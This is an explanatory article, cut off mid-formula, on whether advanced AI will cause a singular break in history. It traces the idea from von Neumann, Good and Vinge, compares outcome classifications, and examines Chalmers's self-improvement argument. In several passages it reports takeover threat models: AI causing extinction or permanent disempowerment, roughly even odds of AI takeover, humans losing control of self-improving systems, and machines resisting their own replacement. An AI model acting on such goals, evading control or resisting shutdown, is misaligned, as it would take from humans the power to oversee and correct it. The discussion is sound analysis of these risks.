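# Whether advanced AI will be a single break in human history, and whether it ends in destruction, human enhancement or something else

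## The forecast and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do work that people need intelligence to do. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, novelists and philosophers, and more recently some heads of AI companies, have forecast that a capable enough AI will split human history into a before and an after. This split is usually called the technological singularity. Some forecasters expect it to end the human species, some expect people to become far more capable and longer-lived than anyone so far, and others expect an outcome that fits neither description.

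Stated in full, the forecast contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People will build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.
2. Its arrival will have no precedent. Life before it will be a poor guide to life after it.
3. One such event will settle what follows, and no later event will reopen the matter.
4. What follows will be destruction, or human enhancement (raising human abilities beyond their natural range by drugs, genes, implants or transfer to a computer), or an outcome of some third kind.

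This bundle of claims has no single author, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. For example, an economist might think that AI will be able to do almost any office job within twenty years, but that firms will adopt it about as slowly as they adopted electricity. She accepts that people will build advanced AI but denies that its arrival is unprecedented. She also rejects the idea of one decisive event, because she expects a few decades of reorganisation instead. She may still worry that somebody will use the technology to kill a great many people.

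The claims also depend on one another, which makes the whole forecast less likely than its parts. Advanced AI cannot cause a break in history unless someone builds it, and the break can hardly settle everything that follows unless it is very large. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that people build advanced AI, a 70% chance of a break if they do, and a 70% chance that the break is decisive if it comes should put only about 34% on all three.

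### What the words mean

Advanced AI is close to what AI companies call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses AGI to mean systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. Advanced AI is restricted to intellectual work, so a system could qualify even if no robot under its control could install a boiler.

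Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Amadori and colleagues record two readings of the term. In the first, the system outperforms the brightest human in every field. In the second, it outperforms the combined intelligence of humanity. No individual could design a modern airliner, but a few thousand engineers working together can. A machine slightly better than the best engineer would therefore meet the first definition in that field but fall well short of the second, unless its owners ran thousands of copies, which is possible with software. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes a definition from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way", and adds that there is no generally accepted technical threshold for its arrival.

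Recursive self-improvement is the process that would lead from advanced AI to superintelligence. An AI system does the research that produces a better AI system, which then does the same research better, and the cycle repeats. AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for the people who develop their successors, though as Outlook India notes, no AI has yet developed a successor entirely on its own. The cycle need not speed up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gains can shrink even as the systems get better at research. If each gain comes faster than the last, the process is called an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same thing, a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond biological humanity as a whole. Older writers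 used "singularity" more loosely.

The most general reason offered for expecting advanced AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide (Bostrom, 2009, *The Future of Humanity*). Human brains are physical objects that do intellectual work, so a machine that does such work is presumably possible, and if the conjecture holds, somebody will eventually have one. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could fail, because a technology might be consistent with physics yet too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or because people might never develop something they could have developed. Research might also stop, in which case the conjecture would not apply. Even if it is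 true, it gives no date, and Bostrom adds that having a capability does not settle how people will use it, or whether they will. The conjecture therefore supports only the claim that advanced AI will arrive sooner or later, and the forecasters who attracted attention claimed much more.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Von Neumann died in 1957, and in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and how it changed the way people live. This acceleration appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

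Both men would have recognized the mathematical meaning of "essential singularity." Near such a point, a function does not settle towards any value. However close one comes, it still swings arbitrarily near to every value, so even knowing the function perfectly up to that point does not reveal what lies at it. A page later, Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting politics from his knowledge of history as a kind of analytic continuation, the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they first knew it. That technique fails at an essential singularity. Read this way, the remark is about the limits of prediction as much as about upheaval, and it gave rise to the claim that the arrival of advanced AI will have no precedent.

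It is weak evidence, though. It is a one-sentence paraphrase from an undated conversation about technology in general, and it gives no argument and doesn't mention AI. Ulam also reports that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were strikingly accurate, but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

AI entered the forecast with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, his paper of 1965 or 1966 (citations differ), opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The paper is mostly about other subjects, such as meaning, information retrieval and a theory of how groups of brain cells store concepts. About four of its fifty-odd pages concern the ultraintelligent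 machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he inferred that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he concluded, would be the last invention that people need ever make.

Many quotations stop there, but the fuller text, which Bookmate reproduces from a later book, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the current dispute over AI is about whether that condition will hold. Good gave the forecast a cause, which von Neumann's remark lacked. His phrase about a last invention also made the forecast change final, because if people need invent nothing more, no later human invention can undo what the machine has done. Readers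 used to the warnings of 2026 will find his tone surprising, since he thought the danger lay in building the machine too late.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a short piece for *Omni* magazine in 1983. He wrote that the creation of intelligences greater than our own would bring history to a kind of singularity, as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He compared the scale of the change to "the rise of human life on Earth".

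Two features of that paper tend to drop out in the retelling. One is that AI was only part of his story. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- a computer that is itself superhumanly intelligent
- a large network that "wakes up", together with its users
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

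Two of the four are kinds of human enhancement. People now usually describe enhancement as a possible result of the break. He thought it could also cause the break, in which case the beings that came after it would be altered humans from the start.

The other feature is that the human era could end without human beings dying out. The same abstract leaves open whether events can be guided so that we may survive. An era can end because something surpasses its leading species, much as the age of the reptiles ended although many reptiles survived.

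Vinge based his timing on one trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware over decades. He reasoned that most of the routes to greater-than-human intelligence depended on better hardware, and that such intelligence would therefore come by about 2023. It had not come by then in any sense most researchers would accept. His error is still growing unless those who date the event to 2026 are right, in which case he missed by three years over a span of thirty, which would be an impressive forecast.

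### How writers sorted the outcomes

Von Neumann (as Ulam reported him), Good and Vinge did not divide the future into three possible outcomes. Later writers introduced the three-way divisions, and they were classifying different things.

The journalist Joel Garreau's book *Radical Evolution* (2005) sets out three scenarios for technologies that change human minds and bodies: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. In Heaven, these technologies conquer disease and perhaps death. In Hell, they bring ruin. In Prevail, people muddle through and keep some control over events. His scheme is the closest of the well-known ones to the division into destruction, enhancement and something else, although AI is only one of the technologies he covers.

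Four years later, Bostrom described four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. On a plateau, the human condition stays roughly the same. In posthumanity, basic features of human life, such as lifespan or mental capacity, have changed radically. This last scenario is not equivalent to Heaven, since Bostrom warned against calling the growth of technological power "progress" because more capability need not make anything better. He was writing about the long-run future of the species, whatever the cause, and listed machine intelligence overtaking biological intelligence among the fundamental questions, along with the colonisation of the galaxy.

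The most recent scheme sorts opinions. Amadori and colleagues went through the public statements of AI experts and found three doctrines in them:

- Holders of the dominance doctrine think that the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain so great an advantage that it can cheaply neutralise every rival's defences.
- Holders of the extinction doctrine expect much the same speed and scale of progress. They differ on whether anyone will be able to control the result, and predict that humanity will die out or suffer permanent disempowerment, which means that people survive but lose for good the power to shape their future.
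- Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. Even where machines do nearly all the work, an economy still exists, and people take part in it as owners and consumers.

The economist who discussed office jobs and electricity belongs to the replacement camp. It is the largest and most varied of the three, with views about society ranging from great optimism to deep pessimism. The camps are not sharply divided, and many of the experts hedge between them.

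| Classification | Destruction | Enhancement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garreau, 2005: technologies that alter human beings | Hell | Heaven | Prevail |
| Bostrom, 2009: long-run futures of humanity, from any cause | Extinction | Posthumanity | Recurrent collapse; plateau |
| Amadori and colleagues, 2025: expert opinion on AI | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No category | Dominance by one power; replacement of human labour |

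These schemes do not match. The column headings do not come from the sources, and some entries fit them loosely. Garreau's three scenarios and the three doctrines of 2025 share only the worst case. Enhancement has its own scenario in 2005 but no doctrine in 2025, by which time the argument had moved to who or what would hold power. The last column is a mixture. It includes a world empire run by the first owner of superintelligence and a world of cheap automated offices, which have little in common except that human beings are alive and not much altered. A claim that outcomes come in three kinds is informative only if the third kind is more definite than "anything else".

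### Who makes the forecast now

For most of its history the forecast came from people at some distance from AI development, but in the autumn of 2026 it came from AI developers. On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge in a lecture to the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok and then told the audience, "The singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He pointed to AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that biologists had designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

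Clark's singularity is milder than the one he quoted from Vinge, who described a point at which our models must be discarded. Clark forecast a disorienting rise in the pace of science, and he advised bankers and ministers on how to prepare so that everyone shares in the benefits. If they can usefully prepare, some of their models still work. He also described his evidence as first signs that AI may be capable of frontier science, which is a cautious premise for such a large announcement.

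Stronger evidence came a month later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero and, through them, how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians thought it the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence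 on humans* (Giella, 2026) was therefore out of date when it reported on 23 November that nobody had checked the work.

Alpöge chose the direction of the work, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the result. This is strong evidence that AI can do intellectual work at the human frontier in one field, but it leaves open how many other fields are like mathematics.

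Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, took the proof as settling the whole question and welcomed the world to the singularity. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered him the same day. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that there are still no cars that drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about twenty hours, and no robots that come close to what an eight-year-old can do without being taught. If superintelligence has to cover virtually all domains of interest, LeCun has the stronger argument. His examples are much weaker evidence against advanced AI, which only has to match people at intellectual work.

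Also on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the statement that drew the most notice. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, and what humanity does over the next year will greatly affect the world it ends up living in. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang argued that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann proof, so models will come to automate it and improve themselves. He expected nearly every field to speed up beyond what humans can understand or monitor, and found it hard to imagine people staying in control of such a process if nothing constrains it.

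The first step is the doubtful one, because a computer could check the Riemann proof in a day, but there is no comparable check for an idea about how to train a better model, which somebody has to try out on expensive hardware. Wang partly concedes this by listing experimentation among the remaining gaps, along with specialist know-how and what he calls plumbing.

Wang disagreed with many of his colleagues that superintelligence is inevitable and its safety the only open problem, a view he called lazy thinking. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and argued for technology that gives all humans more agency. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected in Common Dreams that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang did point to a delay of several months in the launch of Meta's Muse model, and to Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory to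 spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improvement. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, also in Common Dreams, saw no risk that superintelligence is coming and said the danger was the people who own the software.

Paul Christiano made a longer and more quantitative statement the same month. He co-invented a standard method of training AI models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke for himself in three public lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He expects AI to begin automating AI research, as it has with mathematics, and to improve much faster in the next year or two, possibly followed soon by billions of AI agents. He thinks the odds of AI taking over would be roughly even if people built it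 as fast and as easily as they could, and that developers should probably slow down now.

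## What would make an event a break in history

A break in history is a change in the human condition so large that life before it is a poor guide to life after it. People who talk of a break tend to conflate four properties: how much of human life changes, how quickly, whether anyone could undo the change, and whether people could have foreseen life after it. An event can have some of these without the others.

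### Size, speed, irreversibility and unpredictability

Size is how much human life changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into breadth, which is how many areas of life a change reaches, and extremity, which is how far it moves them from what was normal at the time. To check the size of a past change, one can compare basic facts of ordinary life before and after it, such as how many people are alive, how long they live, what they eat, what work they do and who rules them.

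Speed is measured by the time between the first visible effects and when most of the people affected live under the new conditions. A human life is a natural unit, so a change is fast if the same person can be an adult both before and after it. People living through a change that takes fifty generations may never notice it. Slowness also makes a change easier to accept. Bostrom borrows the term "creeping normalcy" from the geographer Jared Diamond to describe a harmful trend that people tolerate because it comes in small steps, although they would have resisted the same outcome if it had come at once.

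Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity meets this standard, since getting rid of it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale by disrupting health care and trade. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, comes close to meeting it too, since almost nobody expects it to be replaced even though many people think it is a poor layout. Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor indicator that an event is a break in history.

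A change is unpredictable to the extent that informed people beforehand could not have described life afterwards. In principle, one can check this by scoring forecasts written before the event, which will rarely be entirely right or entirely wrong. Bostrom points out that anyone who can rule out even one scenario has some foresight. He adds that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. It may be impossible to say where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but easy to say where she will be after five hours, because by then she will have arrived. Similarly, someone might have no idea what the first decade after advanced AI will be like but still have a reasonable view of the eventual outcome.

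The table rates four past changes on these properties. The ratings are rough judgements, and the reasons matter more than the ratings do.

| Change | Size | Speed | Irreversibility | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Very large: people could pass on what they had learned in detail, and all later technology depends on that | Unknown, probably slow: speech leaves no direct traces to date | Complete: no known society has given it up | Complete: nobody could state a forecast without it |
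| Farming | Very large: diet, settlement and population all changed | Very slow: it took thousands of years | High: farming soon fed far more people than wild food could | High: as far as anyone can tell, people did not expect material life to change |
| Industrial Revolution | Very large: incomes, health, work and population left their old paths | Medium: about a century in Britain, longer elsewhere | High: billions of people depend on industrial food, power and medicine | Fairly high: some people expected progress, but nobody in 1750 could have described an economy that runs on electricity |
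| Nuclear weapons | Narrow so far: they changed war and diplomacy between great powers | Very fast: less than seven years from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima | High: states can scrap warheads but cannot unlearn how to make them | Mixed: physicists foresaw the bomb, but many people expected a nuclear war that has not come |

Farming and nuclear weapons are nearly opposite cases. Bostrom estimates that about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, when humans lived as hunter-gatherers, and about 200 million in the year 1, though he calls the figures for early dates very uncertain. That is a fortyfold increase, but over some 8,000 years it amounts to one doubling every 1,500 years, or growth of about 1% in a generation, which nobody could have noticed without a census. A single valley may well have switched to farming within a lifetime or two, but humanity as a whole took much longer.

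The atomic bomb arrived within one war. Governments had to rethink how great powers could fight each other, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat that as a permanent change in how such conflicts work. But most families went on eating, working and bringing up children much as they would have without the bomb, and the washing machine probably changed more of their day.

That rating holds only as long as nobody fights a nuclear war, which could be one of the largest events in history. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are not quite consistent here, because they grade AI by the change it could cause but nuclear weapons by the change they have caused so far. A forecaster who counts the worst that AI might do should also count the worst that nuclear weapons might do.

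The evidence on foresight is weakest for the oldest cases. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Bostrom quotes, argued that until about the beginning of the eighteenth century nearly everyone expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. His evidence includes the papyri and clay tablets of the first stratified societies, whose writers imagined triumph and ruin but never a change in how people lived. Those texts date from thousands of years after farming began, so they are only indirect evidence about the first farmers. If Heilbroner is right, people failed to foresee farming and industry partly because they were not looking for such changes. The next change of that size may be less of a surprise because many people are now looking for one.

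Nothing in the table is known to have been both very large and very fast. People who forecast a sudden break from AI are predicting a change about as large as farming and about as fast as the atomic bomb.

### The human condition as a narrow band

Bostrom's definition of a fundamental change does not depend on speed. He pictures a graph with time along the bottom and the level of technological development up the side. The human condition is a horizontal band, with a pre-human condition below it and a posthuman condition above. When he redraws the graph on a longer scale, the band becomes a thin strip among all the levels that living things and their technology might reach.

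Bostrom draws one steep line, which he labels the singularity scenario, and one gradual line. Both leave the human condition when they rise out of the top of the band. For example, on a gradual path, if average life expectancy, which he put at 67 years, rose by three months every year, it would pass 500 after about 1,700 years. People would then be living in a radically different condition, but no generation along the way would have had much reason to say that history had broken in its time. Bostrom also distinguishes how sudden the change is from how soon it comes. People who expect a singularity usually expect it within a few decades, but one could consistently expect an abrupt transition in the year 2900.

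He counts a condition as posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- a population of more than 1 trillion people
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- cognitive abilities, in a large part of the population, more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum
- near-complete control over what they see, hear and feel, for most people most of the time
- psychological suffering that has become rare
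- any other change of comparable size or depth

Any one feature on the list is enough, and none strictly requires anyone to alter human bodies. A trillion ordinary people spread over several planets would qualify. So would a population whose doctors had stopped ageing, because a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. Bostrom concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. A world in which AI systems governed eight billion unaltered humans could qualify only under the last item, because the other five do not cover who holds power.

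The narrowness of the band is also debatable. A trillion people would be about 150 times the 6.6 billion Bostrom counted in 2007, but those 6.6 billion were already about 1,300 times the population of 10,000 years ago. Proportionally, humanity has grown more within the band than it would need to grow to leave it. Bostrom presents his graphs as schematic, and this is a good reason to read them that way.

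Bostrom's argument that humanity will not stay in the band forever is more robust, because it depends only on time. If the chance of leaving, whether upwards or through extinction, is 1% in each century, the chance of still being inside is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, after 10,000 years, and about 0.004% after 100,000 years. The argument fails if the chance of leaving shrinks towards zero fast enough. Bostrom thinks a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might achieve something like that, if it chose to keep things as they are. The argument makes a fundamental change likely in the end, but it gives no reason to expect the change to be sudden or caused by AI.

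Leaving the band does not have to be final either. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation could fall back into the human condition, though he suggests the risk might decline with time.

### Tests that forecasters use

Forecasters need a test for whether AI is bringing about a break that is easier to apply than a schematic graph. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) used the largest changes in history as a yardstick. He was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know the most that a development in AI could matter. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the farming or industrial revolution. He chose those two because he believed that both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He also thought both had come largely from new technologies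 and ideas, which are products of intelligence.

Since "comparable" leaves plenty of room for judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three descriptions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
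- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but that neither strictly implies the other. The item about jobs, for example, describes an ability, so a system could satisfy it on the day of its release, before any employer had bought it. That makes the item a useful early warning but a poor measure of whether history has changed. The rough definition has the opposite fault, because nobody can be sure that AI has met it until long afterwards.

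It also sets a higher bar than it seems to. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people took the phrase to mean something much smaller, such as the "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the shift that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. An AI that changed the world as much as the Second World War did would therefore fall short.

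Karnofsky's yardstick fits poorly with the claim that the arrival of advanced AI will have no precedent, because an AI that only matched the Industrial Revolution would be transformative in his sense and still have one. He cited farming and industry as precedents to show that it would be a mistake to dismiss such a transition as impossible. Their base rate is weak evidence that another will come soon, since two events in 10,000 years come to about 2% a century. He estimated a chance of at least 10% within twenty years, based mostly on long discussions with AI researchers.

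Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the term needed grades, and proposed three:

- Narrowly transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change in one area of life, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
- Transformative AI could do the same across most important areas of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI could also push the standard measures of human progress and well-being far off their old course, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. Only the farming and industrial revolutions reach this grade.

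Each grade adds a requirement, starting with irreversibility, then breadth, then extremity. Speed and foresight don't count, so farming gets the top grade even though it took several thousand years. The size of the change is also separate from how closely a machine resembles a human mind. Narrower systems that together did most of the jobs in the economy could be radically transformative even if none had fully human-level intelligence, so a break of the largest kind could come before advanced AI.

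Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreed case of a single technology that changed society enough by itself to reach the top grade. Even the steam engine is a disputed candidate, and the great transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies. But they argue that AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention, since it already includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

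Paul Christiano's test measures only the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, he proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

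Bostrom put the doubling time of the world economy at roughly twenty years, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years at more than five times that pace. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could be over in five or six years, which Bostrom would call moderate, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may differ by a century on how long it will last.

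The world output test is the easiest to check because statisticians already measure output. But output may be the wrong thing to measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that AI improves steadily for years but has little effect on the economy until it is almost transformative. Output would then change abruptly even though AI had improved gradually.

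A comment on the post replies with a simple model. It assumes that AI can replace human workers one for one, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total was barely above 1. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years. With some ordinary growth in human output, it would have slightly more than doubled, so the takeoff counts as slow.

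Faster growth changes the result. If AI output rises tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. AI added only about 12% in the four years before that, so this takeoff counts as fast. In the model, the test depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than about threefold a year. That answer is good if AI output grows smoothly from almost nothing, but less convincing if most jobs need some last skill that AI lacks, because output could then jump once AI acquires it.

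A measure based on output can also fail to register a break at all. If the economy grows at 5% a year until an AI system kills everyone in an afternoon, neither doubling happens, so Christiano's test gives no result for the largest possible break.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines a discontinuity in human history as a point after which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". He describes a singularity hypothesis as the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to such a discontinuity. The quantity he considers is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. Other writers use "discontinuity" for a sudden jump in one measured trend, such as the speed of aircraft, which is a much smaller change.

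None of the four properties covers this. In one sense our fate has depended for decades on how a few governments handle their nuclear arsenals, but artificial agents, unlike warheads, might have plans of their own. Thorstad also has a stronger wording, in which agents far more intelligent than ourselves firmly control human destiny. The weaker wording could be true without the stronger one, just as a small country's fate can depend largely on how it deals with a powerful neighbour that doesn't rule it. One way to check which situation we were in would be to ask whether people could still switch the agents off and manage without them.

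Thorstad sets out the hypothesis to reject it, mainly because he doubts that intelligence would grow so fast for so long. His definition is therefore demanding, and milder forecasts can pass some of the other tests while failing his. For example, by 2060 AI might be able to do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that earned 60% of the world's wages in 2016. Output might grow by 9% a year, with human governments still deciding what the machines may do. Karnofsky would call this transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would probably put it in their top grade, since thirty years of such growth would multiply output by thirteen. But growth would be too slow even for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, and Thorstad would see no singularity because people would still be in control.

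## Self-improving AI as the cause of a break

People who expect AI to transform the world within years rather than generations usually argue that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Good made this argument famous in 1965, but he had set it down six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once somebody designs a good enough machine, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He expected the machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

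Good's 1965 argument rests on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outperforms every human at all such activities can design better machines than any human can. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out a step that Good had left implicit. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then it is among the machines humans can design. Any machine it designs that is better than the best humans can design must therefore also be better than the first machine.

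But modern AI systems are built by large teams drawing on decades of published research, so a machine slightly better than the best single researcher might not be able to build its successor alone. It would probably take many copies, and progress would then depend on how many the owner could afford to run. The deduction also shows only that each machine is better than the one before, and even an endless series of improvements can add up to a small total gain.

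### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent has to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
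2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", which are things that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The conclusion is far weaker than the forecasts of 2026, since it would still be correct if superintelligence arrived in 2250. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half.

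He gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The physicist Roger Penrose holds that thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build those processes into an artificial system. The philosopher John Searle holds that a simulated brain might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers replies that the argument depends only on behaviour, because a machine that produces the outputs of a superintelligence will change the world whether or not it understands anything. He concedes that the argument would be in doubt if a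 non-physical mind steered the brain, but he sees little evidence for one. Evolution may also have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence, which would make its success a poor guide to whether we will succeed. The Riemann proof has made the premise easier to believe than it was in 2010, at least for one kind of intellectual work.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on people making the first AI by a method they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but fails this condition, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation may fail it too, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning meets it, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so the premise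 that AI will come from an improvable method looks stronger now than when Chalmers wrote.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that first produced the ideas. A system that learns only by imitating such texts might level off near the ability of the people who wrote them. But machines can also learn without imitating people. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became far better than any human. The rules of those games determine who won, while much of research has no comparable way to judge success.

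Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to superintelligence. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and each generation can improve on the last by the same ratio, the levels run 1.1, 1.1<sup>2</sup>, 1.1<sup>3</sup> and so on, and pass 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, intelligence can level off. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never stop, but they total only about 21%.

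His evidence for the thesis is thin. He says Alan Turing was only slightly better than an average person at designing things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then and doubt that it holds over a long run of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example is about design skill, not intelligence. It is also odd to call the difference small, given what Turing achieved.

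These objections defeat the example, but a more modest version of the thesis can survive. It has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't have to be about intelligence, which some researchers think is not a single measurable thing. Chalmers shows that it can be about any ability, as long as systems with more of that ability are proportionately better at building systems that have it. Programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would matter outside programming only if other abilities, such as doing science or fighting a war, rose with it. It is an open question how closely they would, and Chalmers admits that the link looks more likely for science than for happiness.

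Even if all this is right, humans or machines might choose to stop the process of self-improvement. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle to it. Humans might ban the research, or the machines might see that building their own replacements is against their interests. If developers took Christiano's advice to slow down, that would be an obstacle of this kind.

### How quickly the loop would run

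The three premises concern the size of each step and leave open whether it takes a week or a century. Chalmers takes the simplest model of the timing from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years.

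That model assumes that improvements never get harder to find. A more general one, which economists use for research of all kinds, drops the assumption:

dA/dt = k · A<sup>1−β</sup> · L<sup>λ</sup>

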